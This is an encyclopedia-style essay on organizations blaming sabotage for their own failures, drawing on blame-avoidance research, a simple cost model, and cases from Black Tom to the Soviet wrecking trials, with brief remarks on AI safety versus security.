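# Blaming saboteurs for one's own failures, from Soviet wrecking trials to AI developers

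## What it means to blame sabotage for one's own failure

A sabotage narrative is an organization's claim that a deliberate hostile act, and not its own fault, caused a failure. Suppose a tank at a chemical plant explodes and kills four workers, and the owner announces the next morning that an intruder opened a valve. That announcement is a sabotage narrative whether or not it is true. The owner would have much the same reason to tell this story if a corroded pipe had burst, because it encourages courts, regulators and the workers' families to blame somebody else.

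Blaming an enemy is one form of blame avoidance, which is what officials and managers do to escape or reduce blame for harm, before or after it happens. The Soviet state made "wrecking", or deliberate damage to the economy, a crime, and its prosecutors applied the charge to accidents, breakdowns and missed plans. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and agencies that run AI systems, could also be tempted to blame an enemy when one of their systems does harm.

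### Whom organizations accuse

The accused is usually a foreign state, an insider or an outside hacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives a similar list of adversaries an AI system may face, and adds criminal organizations.

How far anyone can check a claim of sabotage depends on who is blamed. A foreign government will normally deny the act whether or not it is guilty, and the accuser can say that the proof is secret. An accused insider is a named person who can answer the charge through a lawyer. An outside hacker leaves traces mostly in the victim's own computers, so the organization making the claim also holds most of the evidence for it. For example, if a website's owner blames a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which someone floods a site with traffic from many machines until it stops responding, the owner and its suppliers hold the traffic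 records that would confirm this. Deciding who or what caused an event is called attribution, which in computer security means deciding who carried out an attack.

These categories overlap, since a state can pay a hacker or recruit an employee. The word "insider" also doesn't always imply malice. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* quotes a definition from the US government's Insider Threat Task Force that includes anyone who uses authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm their organization. A tired operator who opens the wrong valve would qualify, so a company could accurately report an insider incident when most people would call the event a mistake.

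An accused insider may also be a scapegoat, a person or group blamed for a failure that had mostly other causes. *How to Spot Organizational Scapegoats* (2023) examines the torture of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison and the "Dieselgate" scandal, and concludes that government bodies and private companies both use scapegoating as a strategy. Management can make a scapegoat of a junior employee by alleging only carelessness, whereas a claim of sabotage also alleges intent to do harm.

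### Error, self-interest and lying

Suppose there was no intruder at the plant. The owner may have made an honest mistake in blaming one. In the first hours after an explosion, a cut fence is evidence of an intruder, and a reasonable person could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Such a statement is false but not a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a liar tells another person something the liar believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore be true by accident. In the encyclopedia's example, from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. Likewise, an owner who makes up a story about an intruder is lying even if there was one.

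Self-interest can also shape what the owner sincerely believes, which philosophers call self-deception. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman who has evidence that her firm will fail but maintains that things are picking up and takes out a loan. A motive keeps her from drawing the conclusion that her evidence supports.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, based on psychological research, of how this can happen without any plan to deceive. On this account, people testing a belief try above all to avoid the errors that would harm them most. Wrongly believing in an intruder would do the plant's owner little harm, at least at first, while wrongly believing that bad maintenance killed four people would bring needless guilt and lawsuits. The owner will therefore believe in the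 intruder on thin evidence but demand much more before accepting that the corroded pipe was the cause. Other philosophers hold that self-deception is intentional, but an outside observer would see much the same behavior either way.

A sincere manner is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true. The researchers William von Hippel and Robert Trivers propose that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own falsehoods show fewer signs of lying. Critics say that little data supports this, and some cite findings that people put less trust in those who deceive themselves more.

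The remaining possibility is that the owner knows about the pipe and is lying. The owner could also mislead without lying, by saying that police found a hole in the fence while knowing that the hole was years old. Philosophers call a misleading true statement a palter, and an organization can use one to suggest sabotage without asserting it.

This is harder when the speaker is an organization, because it may not be clear whose belief counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can say NASA believed the O-rings on the space shuttle's booster rockets were safe without implying that most people at NASA thought so. Trivers argues that the agency had strong incentives to present the risk as small, and that its safety unit mishandled and misrepresented data it already had before the O-rings led to the loss of the shuttle Challenger. Some staff knew the risk was greater, but the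 decision-makers discounted them and their evidence. In an organization like that, a press officer can honestly repeat a story that an engineer knows to be false, and there is no clear answer to whether the organization lied.

It is seldom possible to tell from the public record whether managers who blamed sabotage were mistaken, believed it because it suited them, or lied. The record consists mostly of dated statements, and managers could have made the same statement at the same time in all three cases. The people who know what the managers believed usually work for them. A private document from the time of the accusation would settle the question, such as a memo in which the owner discusses the burst pipe while publicly blaming an intruder. Such documents tend to become public when a court orders disclosure or a fallen government's archives open, and many never do.

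### Safety failures and security failures

A safety failure is harm caused by an organization's own design, maintenance, staff or system, while a security failure is harm caused by a hostile actor whom the organization failed to keep out. A system can have excellent protection against one and none against the other. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so the receiver can tell if noise has garbled the text. But an enemy can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against an enemy requires a code that depends on a secret key.

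Jore (2017), in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety*, proposes malice as the dividing line between security and safety. Intention alone doesn't separate them, because people also cause accidents by things they do on purpose. By Jore's test, a worker who deliberately skips an inspection to go home early is a safety problem.

Blaming sabotage reclassifies an event from a safety failure to a security failure. The organization still bears some blame, because keeping enemies out is also its job. Many events are failures of both kinds. An intruder may get in through a gate that nobody repaired, and a valve the intruder opens may kill people only because the plant's alarm was broken.

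With AI too, the harm alone does not reveal its cause. Lin and colleagues point out that an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and that a system which is too trusting by design is easier to manipulate through prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds it text that overrides its instructions. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) likewise observes that attacks can produce the very behavior that safety work tries to prevent. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set, without the operator intending it. An operator who sees this happen may not know at first whether an outsider was involved.

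Sabotage does occur, and one of the best-documented cases was also a safety failure. On July 30, 1916, an explosion destroyed Black Tom, a depot in Jersey City, New Jersey, that shipped American munitions to Britain, France and Russia. In 1939 an international claims commission found that German agents had set the fires and held Germany responsible. The depot had no fence and fewer than ten guards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1916 Black Tom Explosion in Jersey City*, and its staff routinely ignored safety rules. A barge carrying 100,000 pounds of TNT should have been offshore that night, but its owner had tied it to the pier to save a twenty-five-dollar mooring fee, with no intent to cause harm.

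### Five questions for any claim of sabotage

Since the state of mind behind a claim is usually out of reach, it is more useful to ask about things that leave a record:

1. **When did the organization first make the claim?** A claim made within hours comes before most of the evidence. One that appears only after inspectors have found fault comes when the organization needs it most.
2. **What did the claimant stand to lose?** The stakes may be damages, a contract, an office or a prison sentence.
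3. **What physical or digital evidence did it offer?** Tool marks, chemical residue and server logs count. An enemy's motive, without anything more, does not.
4. **Who checked the evidence?** The best answer is an independent inquiry, meaning an investigation by a body that neither ran the failed system nor answers to those who did.
5. **Did the claimant change position when evidence came in?** An organization that made an honest error can withdraw the claim. One that persists risks a cover-up penalty, the extra cost it bears when someone exposes a false or unsupported explanation.

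No single answer settles a case, as Black Tom shows. Police arrested senior officials of the Lehigh Valley Railroad, which owned the depot, within a day of the explosion. History News Network's *85 Years Before 9-11 ... Manhattan Was Blasted* recounts that company officials faced charges of gross negligence, and that after the war the railroad, under pressure from civil suits, wanted to shift the blame. Its claim against Germany was late and self-interested, but it was correct.

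Gathering and checking the physical evidence took much longer. *Preliminary Inventory of Records Relating to United States Claims* (Ulibarri and Heppner, 1962) records that the commission dismissed the claims in October 1930 for lack of conclusive evidence, although it accepted that Germany had authorized a sabotage campaign in the United States. It also accepted that German agents had admitted to destroying Black Tom, but it took the admissions for boasting, according to *Proskauer Lecture 2023* (Ives, 2023), a report of a talk by the lawyer Paul Friedland. The commission thought most of the witnesses were liars, including two confessed saboteurs, Paul Hilken and Fred Herrmann, whom it called "liars, not presumptive but proven", according to *The Explosion and the Testimony* (Nelson, 2012).

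The American side then produced a coded message from one German agent to another, written in lemon juice and pinpricks on the pages of a January 1917 magazine. The commission agreed that the message would decide the case if genuine, but at first rejected it because it distrusted the man who said he had found it. The case files that Ulibarri and Heppner list include expert opinions on forged documents and on how fast paper deteriorates. In June 1939 the American commissioner found the message authentic, and the umpire, Justice Owen Roberts of the US Supreme Court, agreed that Germany's submissions had "seriously misled" the commission. The award was $21,157,000, apparently before interest.

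Even that ruling was open to question. Two Americans decided the case because the German commissioner had withdrawn in March, and the New York Public Library's *New York on the Front Line* (2015) describes the evidence as "less-than-conclusive". Historians nonetheless generally accept the result. In 1930 the tribunal had been badly wrong about who was lying to it, despite having years to consider the case and sworn testimony to read. The outcome changed largely because of a document that experts could examine.

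### False claims that nobody exposed

Anyone who studies sabotage narratives faces a selection problem, because false claims stay in the record as real sabotage unless somebody exposes them. Suppose organizations make 100 claims of sabotage, 40 of them false, and inquiries expose 10 of the 40. A historian would find 10 false claims and 90 that still stand, and would have no direct way to tell which 30 of the 90 are false.

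Mistaking sabotage for an accident also distorts the record. For years, officials treated the Black Tom explosion as an accident, and President Woodrow Wilson called it "a regrettable incident at a private railroad terminal". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, investigators quickly dismissed sabotage because the depot had already had three smaller explosions, the country had no dedicated intelligence service, and most political leaders wanted to stay out of the war. Investigators and governments, like owners, can have an interest in which explanation is accepted, and here that interest favored an accident.

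Whether a false claim of sabotage is exposed depends on whether an inquiry had the power to demand documents, whether archives later opened and how clumsy the story was. So nobody can work out from the known cases how often organizations lie about sabotage. Those cases also make the penalty for a cover-up look more certain than it is, because they include only the liars who were caught.

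## When blaming an enemy costs less than admitting a fault

An organization that knowingly blames an enemy for its own fault must expect to fare better than if it admitted the fault. Research on blame avoidance helps explain why. Most of it concerns politicians and civil servants, who seldom accuse anyone of sabotage, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies and armed forces.

### Why officials fear blame

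Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about winning credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. A minister gets little credit for keeping a hundred bridges standing but may lose office if one falls. So politicians look for scapegoats, pass decisions to others, keep awkward subjects off the agenda, and even give up powers that could have earned them credit.

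Disasters intensify this fear because they leave most people worse off. In *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, Kuipers and Brändström write that people argue after a disaster about how it could have happened, whether the response was good enough and what should change. Blaming sabotage gives the first question an answer that favors the organization. It also affects what people think should change, since a plant damaged by an intruder needs more guards, while one with a corroded pipe needs new pipes and perhaps new managers.

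The British political scientist Christopher Hood argues that blame requires two perceptions. People must think that someone suffered avoidable harm, and that a particular person or organization was responsible for it. An official can therefore try to avoid blame by denying that anything went badly wrong, or by admitting the harm and denying responsibility. When an explosion has killed four workers, nobody can deny the harm, but the owner can still dispute responsibility by claiming sabotage, and can mourn the dead in the same statement.

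### Where a claim of sabotage fits

Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, distinguish three kinds of blame avoidance:

- **Agency strategies** limit an official's formal responsibility, for example by delegating a task to a separate body.
- **Policy strategies** remove discretion, so that officials can say they followed a fixed procedure, or favor whatever policy will attract the least criticism.
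- **Presentational strategies** try to change what people think, through spin, excuses and justifications.

Delegation and fixed procedures protect officials from blame only if they are set up before something goes wrong. A sabotage story changes how the failure is presented, so an organization that prepared nothing can still use it afterward. Earlier delegation can make the story more useful. If the plant's owner had hired a contractor to guard the gate, the owner could blame an intruder and leave the contractor to answer for letting the intruder in.

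Hood and colleagues expected officials under attack in the press to retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally admitting both. A sabotage narrative belongs in the middle stage, under the position "claim others responsible". The researchers tested the idea on two failures of British school-leaving examinations. In Scotland in 2000, nearly 17,000 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, a dispute over grading standards led to a review that raised the final grades of 1,945 candidates.

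The researchers followed about 100 days of coverage in six newspapers and classified each response by ministers and exam bodies. In both countries, ministers took two to three weeks from the start of the press storm to admit the problem and their responsibility for it. But the order of the responses was messier than the theory predicted. Scottish ministers announced a review before they tried to play the problem down, and the head of the Scottish exam agency resigned on the third day.

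Neither case involved an alleged enemy, so they support the general idea of a staged retreat but provide no direct evidence about sabotage. They also don't show that the retreat works. No response by Scottish ministers had a detectable effect on the next day's level of blame. In England, blame mostly fell after ministers had promised a remedy, and it rose after two early rebuttals. Times Higher Education's *The Blame Game* (2011), a review of Hood's book of the same name, quotes his warning that researchers lack "anything approaching a systematic test" of these strategies. Some later experiments, including those in Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (2022), suggest that leaders do better by accepting blame.

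How damaging it is to admit a fault also depends on the political system. *Confront or concede?* presented the same hypothetical scandals to senior figures in the Netherlands, where parties govern by coalition and compromise, and in the Australian state of New South Wales, where the majority party usually governs alone. A staged retreat was the dominant expectation only in New South Wales. *Policy Controversies and Political Blame Games* (Hinterleitner 2020) compared fifteen controversies in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States and likewise found that each democracy handles them in its own way.

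### A simple decision rule

The rule below models the choice between admitting a fault and alleging an attack as a comparison of what someone stands to lose from each. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the blame avoidance literature.

Suppose an organization knows that it was at fault, and that its managers care only about the total cost to the organization. Let:

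- **A** be the cost of admitting the fault;
- **S** be the cost the organization still bears if everyone believes there was an attack, since people will ask why it let the attacker in;
- **C** be the cover-up penalty, which comes on top of A if someone exposes the claim;
- **p** be the chance of exposure.

Admitting the fault costs A for certain. Claiming an attack costs S if the claim survives and A + C if it doesn't, so its expected cost is (1 − p)S + p(A + C). The claim pays when this is less than A, which rearranges to:

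p < (A − S) / (A − S + C)

The numerator, A − S, is what the organization saves if people believe its claim of an attack. Suppose admitting the fault costs 100, blaming an attack costs 40 if people believe it, and the cover-up penalty is 140. Blaming an attack then has the lower expected cost if the chance of exposure is below 60/200, or 30 percent. Its average cost is 80 at a 20 percent chance of exposure and 120 at a 40 percent chance, compared with 100 for admitting the fault.

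Suppose the organization says only that it "cannot rule out sabotage". If inspectors later find the corroded pipe, the spokesman can point out that he never said there was an intruder. With a penalty of 20 instead of 140, the claim is better for the organization than admitting the fault if the chance of exposure is below 60/80, or 75 percent. A hedge will probably persuade fewer people, which raises S, but it can still be the better choice when the risk of exposure is quite high.

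| Situation | A | S | C | Claim pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm claim of an attack | 100 | 40 | 140 | 30% |
| Hedged claim, equally persuasive | 100 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| Hedged claim, less persuasive | 100 | 70 | 20 | 60% |
| Firm claim by an organization that sells security | 100 | 80 | 140 | 12.5% |
| Firm claim to hide a worse fault | 200 | 40 | 140 | 53% |

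An organization that sells security, such as a bank vault company, gains little by alleging a break-in, because its customers pay it to prevent break-ins. The last row is more troubling, because the temptation to lie grows if the underlying fault gets worse while the penalty for lying stays the same. Deterring false claims about the worst accidents would require legal penalties that rise with the seriousness of what the claim conceals.

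Voters can quickly punish a government for blaming the wrong enemy. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid on March 11, 2004, the Spanish government of José María Aznar insisted that the Basque separatist group ETA was the main suspect, while evidence mounted against Islamists. Kuipers and Brändström note that critics accused Aznar of misleading the public and that voters turned his government out three days after the attack. The attack was real, so the dispute was over which enemy to blame. Islamist terrorism was the more damaging answer for a government that had backed the unpopular invasion of Iraq. Anger about the war also lost the government votes, so the defeat doesn't show how many it lost for misleading people.

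Exposure often takes much longer. Kuipers and Brändström report that accident investigations usually finish within a year or two but that trials can last far longer. Courts were still hearing cases about the 1989 disaster at Hillsborough football stadium in England thirty years later. By then the people responsible may have retired. In the first example in the table, a manager who is exposed loses 240 in all. A manager who expects exposure to come late, and so counts that loss as only 160, would make the claim whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 percent.

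A true claim of sabotage can benefit the claimant as much as a false one, but an honest claimant should be more willing to have the claim checked. Giving outside investigators the wreckage, maintenance records and server logs makes a false claim more likely to be exposed, while an honest claimant risks comparatively little by sharing them. Even honest organizations have secrets to protect, so a refusal is suspicious but doesn't prove dishonesty.

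### When an accident is the easier story

If S is greater than A, the organization would rather people blamed an accident than an attack. A false claim of sabotage then never benefits it, however small the risk of exposure. It is instead tempted to pass off a real attack as an accident, and the same rule applies with A and S swapped. For example, if a believed accident costs 40, an admitted attack costs 100 and the cover-up penalty is 140, calling the attack an accident is worthwhile when the chance of exposure is below 30 percent.

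Russia's account of the cruiser Moskva is a likely example. The cruiser, flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, sank on April 14, 2022, seven weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit the ship with two Neptune anti-ship missiles, and American officials soon agreed. Russia's defense ministry said a fire had set off ammunition on board, and later that the damaged ship had sunk in stormy seas while under tow.

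This story made the navy look bad, since it implied that sailors had let a fire reach the ammunition on one of their most important warships. The ministry presumably thought it would be worse to admit that Ukraine, which had hardly any navy left, had hit a ship carrying long-range air defenses. Armed forces also have a reason unrelated to blame for hiding successful enemy attacks, because the enemy learns which weapons work when a hit is confirmed.

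The Egyptian government faced a similar choice over Metrojet flight 9268. On October 31, 2015, the Russian airliner broke up over the Sinai peninsula after taking off from the resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 224 people on board. The local branch of the Islamic State said it had brought the plane down. Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, dismissed this as propaganda, and in December the head of the Egyptian investigation said he had so far found no evidence of terrorism.

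Egypt had reason to prefer a mechanical failure as the explanation for the Metrojet crash, since that would have been mainly the airline's problem. A bomb would mean that somebody had got it through security at an Egyptian airport, and it would threaten a tourist industry on which the country depended. Metrojet had the opposite interest. Within two days of the crash, one of its managers ruled out technical faults and pilot error and said that only an external impact could explain it. Egypt and Metrojet both spoke before investigators had established a cause, and each favored the explanation that blamed somebody else.

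Like the railroad's claim over Black Tom, Metrojet's claim that its plane was not at fault served the company's interests and appears to have been largely correct. On November 17 the head of Russia's security service announced that a homemade bomb had destroyed the aircraft. The following February Sisi said publicly that whoever brought down the plane had wanted to damage tourism and Egypt's relations with Russia.

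Egypt's caution gained it little. Britain stopped flights to Sharm el-Sheikh within five days of the crash, and Russia stopped flights to the whole country within a week. Both governments had their own intelligence and did not need Egypt to confirm a bomb, so the chance of exposure was high from the start. Some Egyptian officials may simply have been waiting for evidence, as investigators should.

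### When a victim should name its attacker

A real victim may also keep quiet. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a formal model of when the victim of a cyberattack should publicly name the attacker. In this two-player game, an attacker decides whether to strike, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

The outcome depends on whether the attacker is vulnerable to blame, meaning that it suffers when the victim names it, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because publicity would damage the attacker's standing. If the attacker isn't vulnerable, naming it accomplishes nothing and publicizes the victim's weakness. But silence also carries a risk, since the public may demand to know why its government is doing nothing.

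A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable should always name it. If it knows the attacker is invulnerable, it should speak only when silence would cost more than a futile accusation. The interesting case is a victim that isn't sure. Write *g* for the gain from naming a vulnerable attacker, *w* for the cost of naming an invulnerable one, *n* for the cost of silence and *v* for the victim's estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable. (Edwards and colleagues use C where *w* appears here.) Naming the attacker is worth *vg* − (1 − *v*)*w* on average, and silence is worth −*n*, so the victim should speak when:

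*v* > (*w* − *n*) / (*g* + *w*)

The article's conclusion gives a different formula, but this one follows from the payoffs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *g* is 30, *w* is 50 and *n* is 10. The victim should then name the attacker if it is more than 50 percent confident that the attacker is vulnerable. That threshold falls to 25 percent if public anger raises *n*, the loss from staying silent, to 30, and to zero if *n* reaches 50.

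Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria did not immediately accuse Israel of destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it had no good way to retaliate, and an accusation without retaliation would have made it look weak. They suggest that Iran may have kept quiet for the same reason about Stuxnet, a cyberattack presumed to be the work of the United States and Israel. In 2016, the US government publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Barack Obama doubted that public shaming would change Russian behavior. Edwards and colleagues think growing public pressure had made silence too damaging.

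These examples fit the model, but the researchers chose them after the fact, and nobody can directly observe how much damage silence would have done. The model has so many unknown quantities that it can fit most outcomes. Edwards and colleagues offer it as a guide to the questions a government should ask, and they say the answers will be hard to estimate.

Their model and the decision rule apply to different situations. Edwards and colleagues assume that an attack took place, and they explicitly exclude cases where the victim accuses someone it knows to be innocent. The victim in their model wants to hurt the attacker or restore its own reputation. An organization hiding a fault wants someone else to blame, and an enemy that nobody can punish may serve that purpose well. The prospect of looking weak deters Syria from making an accusation, but a company that has just killed four workers may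 prefer looking weak to looking negligent.

Both approaches imply that public anger encourages accusations. When silence would anger the public, even an honest victim has reason to name a culprit before it knows whether it can support the accusation. The accusation may then be wrong, because evidence in computer attacks is easy to fake and hard to trace. When denial-of-service attacks hit Estonia in 2007, early accusations fell on Russia, which denied responsibility. Edwards and colleagues cite the case to show how hard it is to tell whether attackers are acting for themselves or for a state. They note that the authorities eventually fined an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. That conviction did not settle whether anyone in the Russian government was involved.

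### What the rule leaves out

The decision rule assumes that the manager knows the truth and weighs the risks calmly. Managers who sincerely believe there was an attack see no risk in claiming one, so they may act in ways that look reckless. In the first example in the table, suppose a manager has half convinced himself that there was an intruder and puts the chance of exposure at 10 percent, when it is really 50 percent. He expects the claim to cost 60, but its true expected cost is 140, well above the cost of admitting the fault. A claim that ends in disaster for the organization is therefore poor evidence that its managers were lying, since a clever liar would not have made it.

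The rule also treats the organization as a single person. In practice, each explanation harms different people, so they may want different explanations. A plant's head of maintenance loses her job if the pipe was corroded, and its head of security loses his if there was an intruder. Each has reason to collect evidence against the other, which raises the chance that somebody will expose a false claim.

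Something similar happened in the English examinations affair, when the education minister dismissed the head of the exam regulator, who then denied responsibility and made damaging allegations about the minister's own involvement. The government had to defend itself again. Princeton University Press, which published Hood's book, says he argues that blame games can help establish who was responsible. They do so only if the rivals can speak freely. A company that settles with a dismissed manager in return for silence prevents one of the people most likely to contradict it from speaking.

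Organizations speak to several audiences at once, and a story that helps with one may do harm with another. Kuipers and Brändström distinguish the news media, accident investigators, courts and political inquiries, and add that each influences the others. A chemical company that blames a saboteur may impress reporters but frighten people who live near its other plants. Blaming a foreign state can also endanger an insurance payment, because many policies exclude acts of war. Insurers cited such an exclusion when they refused claims by the drug company Merck over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments had blamed on Russia, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck.

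Audiences also differ in what they can find out and whether they can punish a false story. Foreign governments had good reason to disbelieve Russia's account of the Moskva's sinking almost at once, but they already opposed Russia in the war and could do little more to punish it. Russians had less access to independent reporting, and under a law passed the previous month, they could be imprisoned for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. The defense ministry first said that the whole crew was safe, but parents who could not find their sons publicly challenged that claim. Eight days after the sinking, the ministry said that one sailor had died and 27 were missing.

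## The Soviet wrecking trials, 1928 to 1937

Between 1928 and 1937, Soviet courts convicted engineers and officials of deliberately causing explosions, breakdowns and shortages, usually on behalf of a foreign power. The state owned the mines and factories, so the trials let it blame saboteurs for the repeated failures of its own enterprises. It also controlled the police, courts and newspapers, and for decades nobody in the country could safely contradict it. Historians have since worked through many of its archives, and for the coal mines of western Siberia they can compare prosecutors' allegations with what officials had written about the same mines years earlier.

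### Targets, untrained miners and accidents

Under the First Five-Year Plan (1928 to 1932), Joseph Stalin's government tried to build heavy industry very quickly. Moshe Lewin, in *The Disappearance of Planning in the Plan*, calls the plan infeasible and describes how dangerous it became to disagree with it. An economist who gave an opinion on growth rates in 1928 or 1929 risked trial and prison in 1930, and death from 1935 on.

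The Kuzbass, a coalfield in western Siberia, was supposed to raise its annual output from 2.4 million tons in 1928 to 10.5 million in 1932. According to Landau (2015), *Specialists, Spies, “Special Settlers”, and Prisoners of War*, it nearly did so, but with workers who hardly stayed long enough to learn the job. In 1932 the state coal company registered about 60,000 new workers and lost about 60,000, while employing some 32,000 at any one time. Most of the newcomers were peasants, many of them fleeing famine. The company also used families the secret police had deported from their farms.

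As the miners moved to deeper and thicker seams, they had to fill the spaces they had dug out. They had only 40 percent of the timber they needed, so they left pillars of coal standing. This wasted about half the coal, and the coal left behind gave off gas and could catch fire by itself. In 1933 a government commission told the mines to fill the spaces with clay. Officials then exempted some pits at the town of Prokopyevsk, because steelworks in the Urals urgently needed their coal.

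Reported accidents in the Kuzbass rose from almost 6,000 in 1931 to more than 20,000 in 1936. The death rate stayed at about 2.5 per 1,000 workers, so a larger workforce or fuller reporting may explain part of the rise. Landau notes that people at the time blamed the Stakhanov movement, a campaign begun in 1935 that rewarded miners and other workers for record output. Managers who kept to the plan risked a fire, but slowing production for safety risked missing the plan. Both the managers and the officials who set their targets therefore had strong reason to avoid blame.

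### What counted as wrecking

Article 58 of the Russian criminal code dealt with "counter-revolutionary" crimes. Its seventh clause covered wrecking, which meant undermining state industry, transport, trade or finance for a counter-revolutionary purpose. Other clauses covered destroying property by explosion or fire and deliberately neglecting one's duties. The law required a hostile purpose, but in practice prosecutors inferred it from the damage or obtained a confession.

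Prosecutors counted almost any kind of poor performance as damage, though every large enterprise performs poorly in some ways. In the first of the big trials, the alleged wrecking included wasting capital, lowering quality, raising costs and mistreating workers, according to Peter Solomon's *Shakhty Trial*.

The clauses on foreign contacts were just as broad. *Wreckers on Trial* (Rothstein, 1931), a pro-Soviet edition of one trial record, reprints three of them. Dealing with a foreign state for counter-revolutionary ends carried the death penalty unless there were mitigating circumstances. Espionage included passing on economic information that was not secret but that officials had banned from publication. An engineer who told a former employer abroad how much coal a mine produced could fall under that clause.

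| Trial | Defendants | Alleged foreign backers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakhty, 1928 | 53 mining engineers and technicians, three of them German | Former mine owners abroad, French finance, Polish intelligence | 49 convictions, 11 death sentences, 5 executions |
| Industrial Party, 1930 | 8 senior engineers and planners | The French general staff and Russian exiles | 5 death sentences, all commuted |
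| Metro-Vickers, 1933 | 6 British engineers and about a dozen Soviet citizens | British intelligence | Prison for most; 3 Britons expelled, 1 acquitted |
| Kemerovo, 1936 | 9 engineers and mine officials, one of them German | German agents, working with followers of Leon Trotsky | 9 death sentences, 3 later commuted |

### Shakhty and the Industrial Party

Shakhty is a mining town in southern Russia, on the edge of the Donbas coalfield. Solomon writes that the regional secret police fabricated the conspiracy there. The trial lasted six weeks in Moscow, before film cameras, a hundred journalists and a different audience each day. The prosecutor, Nikolai Krylenko, described a network with centers in Moscow, Warsaw, Berlin and Paris. According to Spartacus Educational's *Shakhty Trial*, he said couriers had brought money and instructions from the mines' former owners to engineers in Shakhty.

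Krylenko relied on confessions but did not have enough. Twenty-three defendants insisted they were innocent, and a few others withdrew their confessions in court. The judges acquitted four people, gave four others suspended sentences, and condemned eleven to death. The state shot five of the eleven in July 1928.

Days before the verdict, *Donetz Trials* (1928), an article in New Zealand's Southland Times, reported a belief that the secret police had "discovered" the plot to cover up the failure of Soviet management. The article did not say who believed this, but it mentioned that Soviet inspectors had reported drunkenness and idleness in the mines before anyone accused the German engineers. Reports written before an accusation are better evidence than anything written after it, because their writers could not yet know what story they would need to support.

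The Industrial Party trial, held in Moscow in November and December 1930, introduced a charge that Rothstein considered new, "planned wrecking". Prosecutors accused the eight defendants of drawing up bad economic plans on purpose, so that industry would fall into disorder and France could organize an invasion. They could now use the state's economic plan as evidence of the crime, without needing a broken machine or a burned-out mine.

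A plan could be treated as wrecking whether it was too slow or too fast. One defendant, Vladimir Ochkin, said that the group had favored slower industrialization. The chief defendant, Leonid Ramzin, said that from late 1929 it had tried to cause a crisis by speeding the plan up too much. Speeding up the plan was also official policy. In *The Modern Inquisition*, a hostile account, the British socialist Dewar (1953) argues that both men were describing an ordinary disagreement among experts about how fast industry could grow.

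All eight pleaded guilty. Every other witness was also in custody and incriminated himself. One was a professor who had helped prosecute the Shakhty case and now confessed that he had belonged to the conspiracy all along. The court accepted newspaper articles, including some by the French statesman Raymond Poincaré, as proof of the French connection. The indictment named two Russian exiles as future ministers in the government that the invaders would install, but Dewar points out that one had died in 1924 and the other in 1925.

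The government commuted the five death sentences the day after the court passed them, saying that the men had confessed and exposed their organization. Ramzin later returned to a senior post and received a decoration. Reinstating him would have been a strange risk if the government believed he had plotted a foreign invasion, although it was also very short of engineers.

### What the British engineers showed about confessions

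The third trial was almost an experiment on confessions, because the same investigators handled both the British and the Soviet defendants. In March 1933, the secret police arrested several engineers from Metropolitan-Vickers, a British company that was installing equipment at Soviet power stations. Prosecutors charged six of them and some Soviet colleagues with wrecking and espionage.

Every Soviet defendant pleaded guilty, while five of the six Britons pleaded not guilty. During the investigation, two of the five, Leslie Thornton and Allan Monkhouse, had signed statements admitting partial guilt, but they repudiated them in open court. Dewar attributes the difference in pleas to the Soviet defendants being wholly in the power of the people trying them, which the British were not. The British embassy had pressed for a quick investigation, and even the prosecutor said that an examination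 that would normally take weeks had to be finished in days.

Two Britons confessed in custody and retracted their confessions in public. The pleas could in principle be explained by the Russians being guilty and the Britons innocent, but these reversals could not. A confession from one of these trials is therefore mostly evidence of how much power the interrogators had over the person who made it.

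The court sent Thornton and one other Briton to prison, expelled three and acquitted one. Britain responded by banning most Soviet imports, and lifted the ban when Moscow released the two prisoners that July. In terms of the decision rule, Britain had imposed a cost on the accuser, which no Soviet defendant could do.

Dewar also notes that the foreign enemy in the confessions always matched Soviet foreign policy at the time. It was France in 1930, and Germany and Japan later in the decade. This fits the idea that interrogators wrote the plots, but real threats also change over time, and by 1936 the Soviet Union had good reason to fear Germany. The match would matter little if prosecutors had produced independent evidence of the foreign orders, but they produced none.

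### The explosion at Kemerovo

On September 22, 1936, methane exploded in the Central Mine at Kemerovo, in the Kuzbass. Ten miners died and fifteen were severely injured. Landau writes that explosions and fires had already been growing more frequent over the previous two years.

Local party and police officials set up a commission of inquiry at once. Before it finished, the secret police arrested the head of the mine and its leading engineers. Landau concludes that the officials cared less about finding the cause than about deciding whom to blame. Four days after the explosion, Stalin replaced the head of the secret police with Nikolai Yezhov, who later directed the mass arrests and executions of 1937 and 1938 known as the Great Terror.

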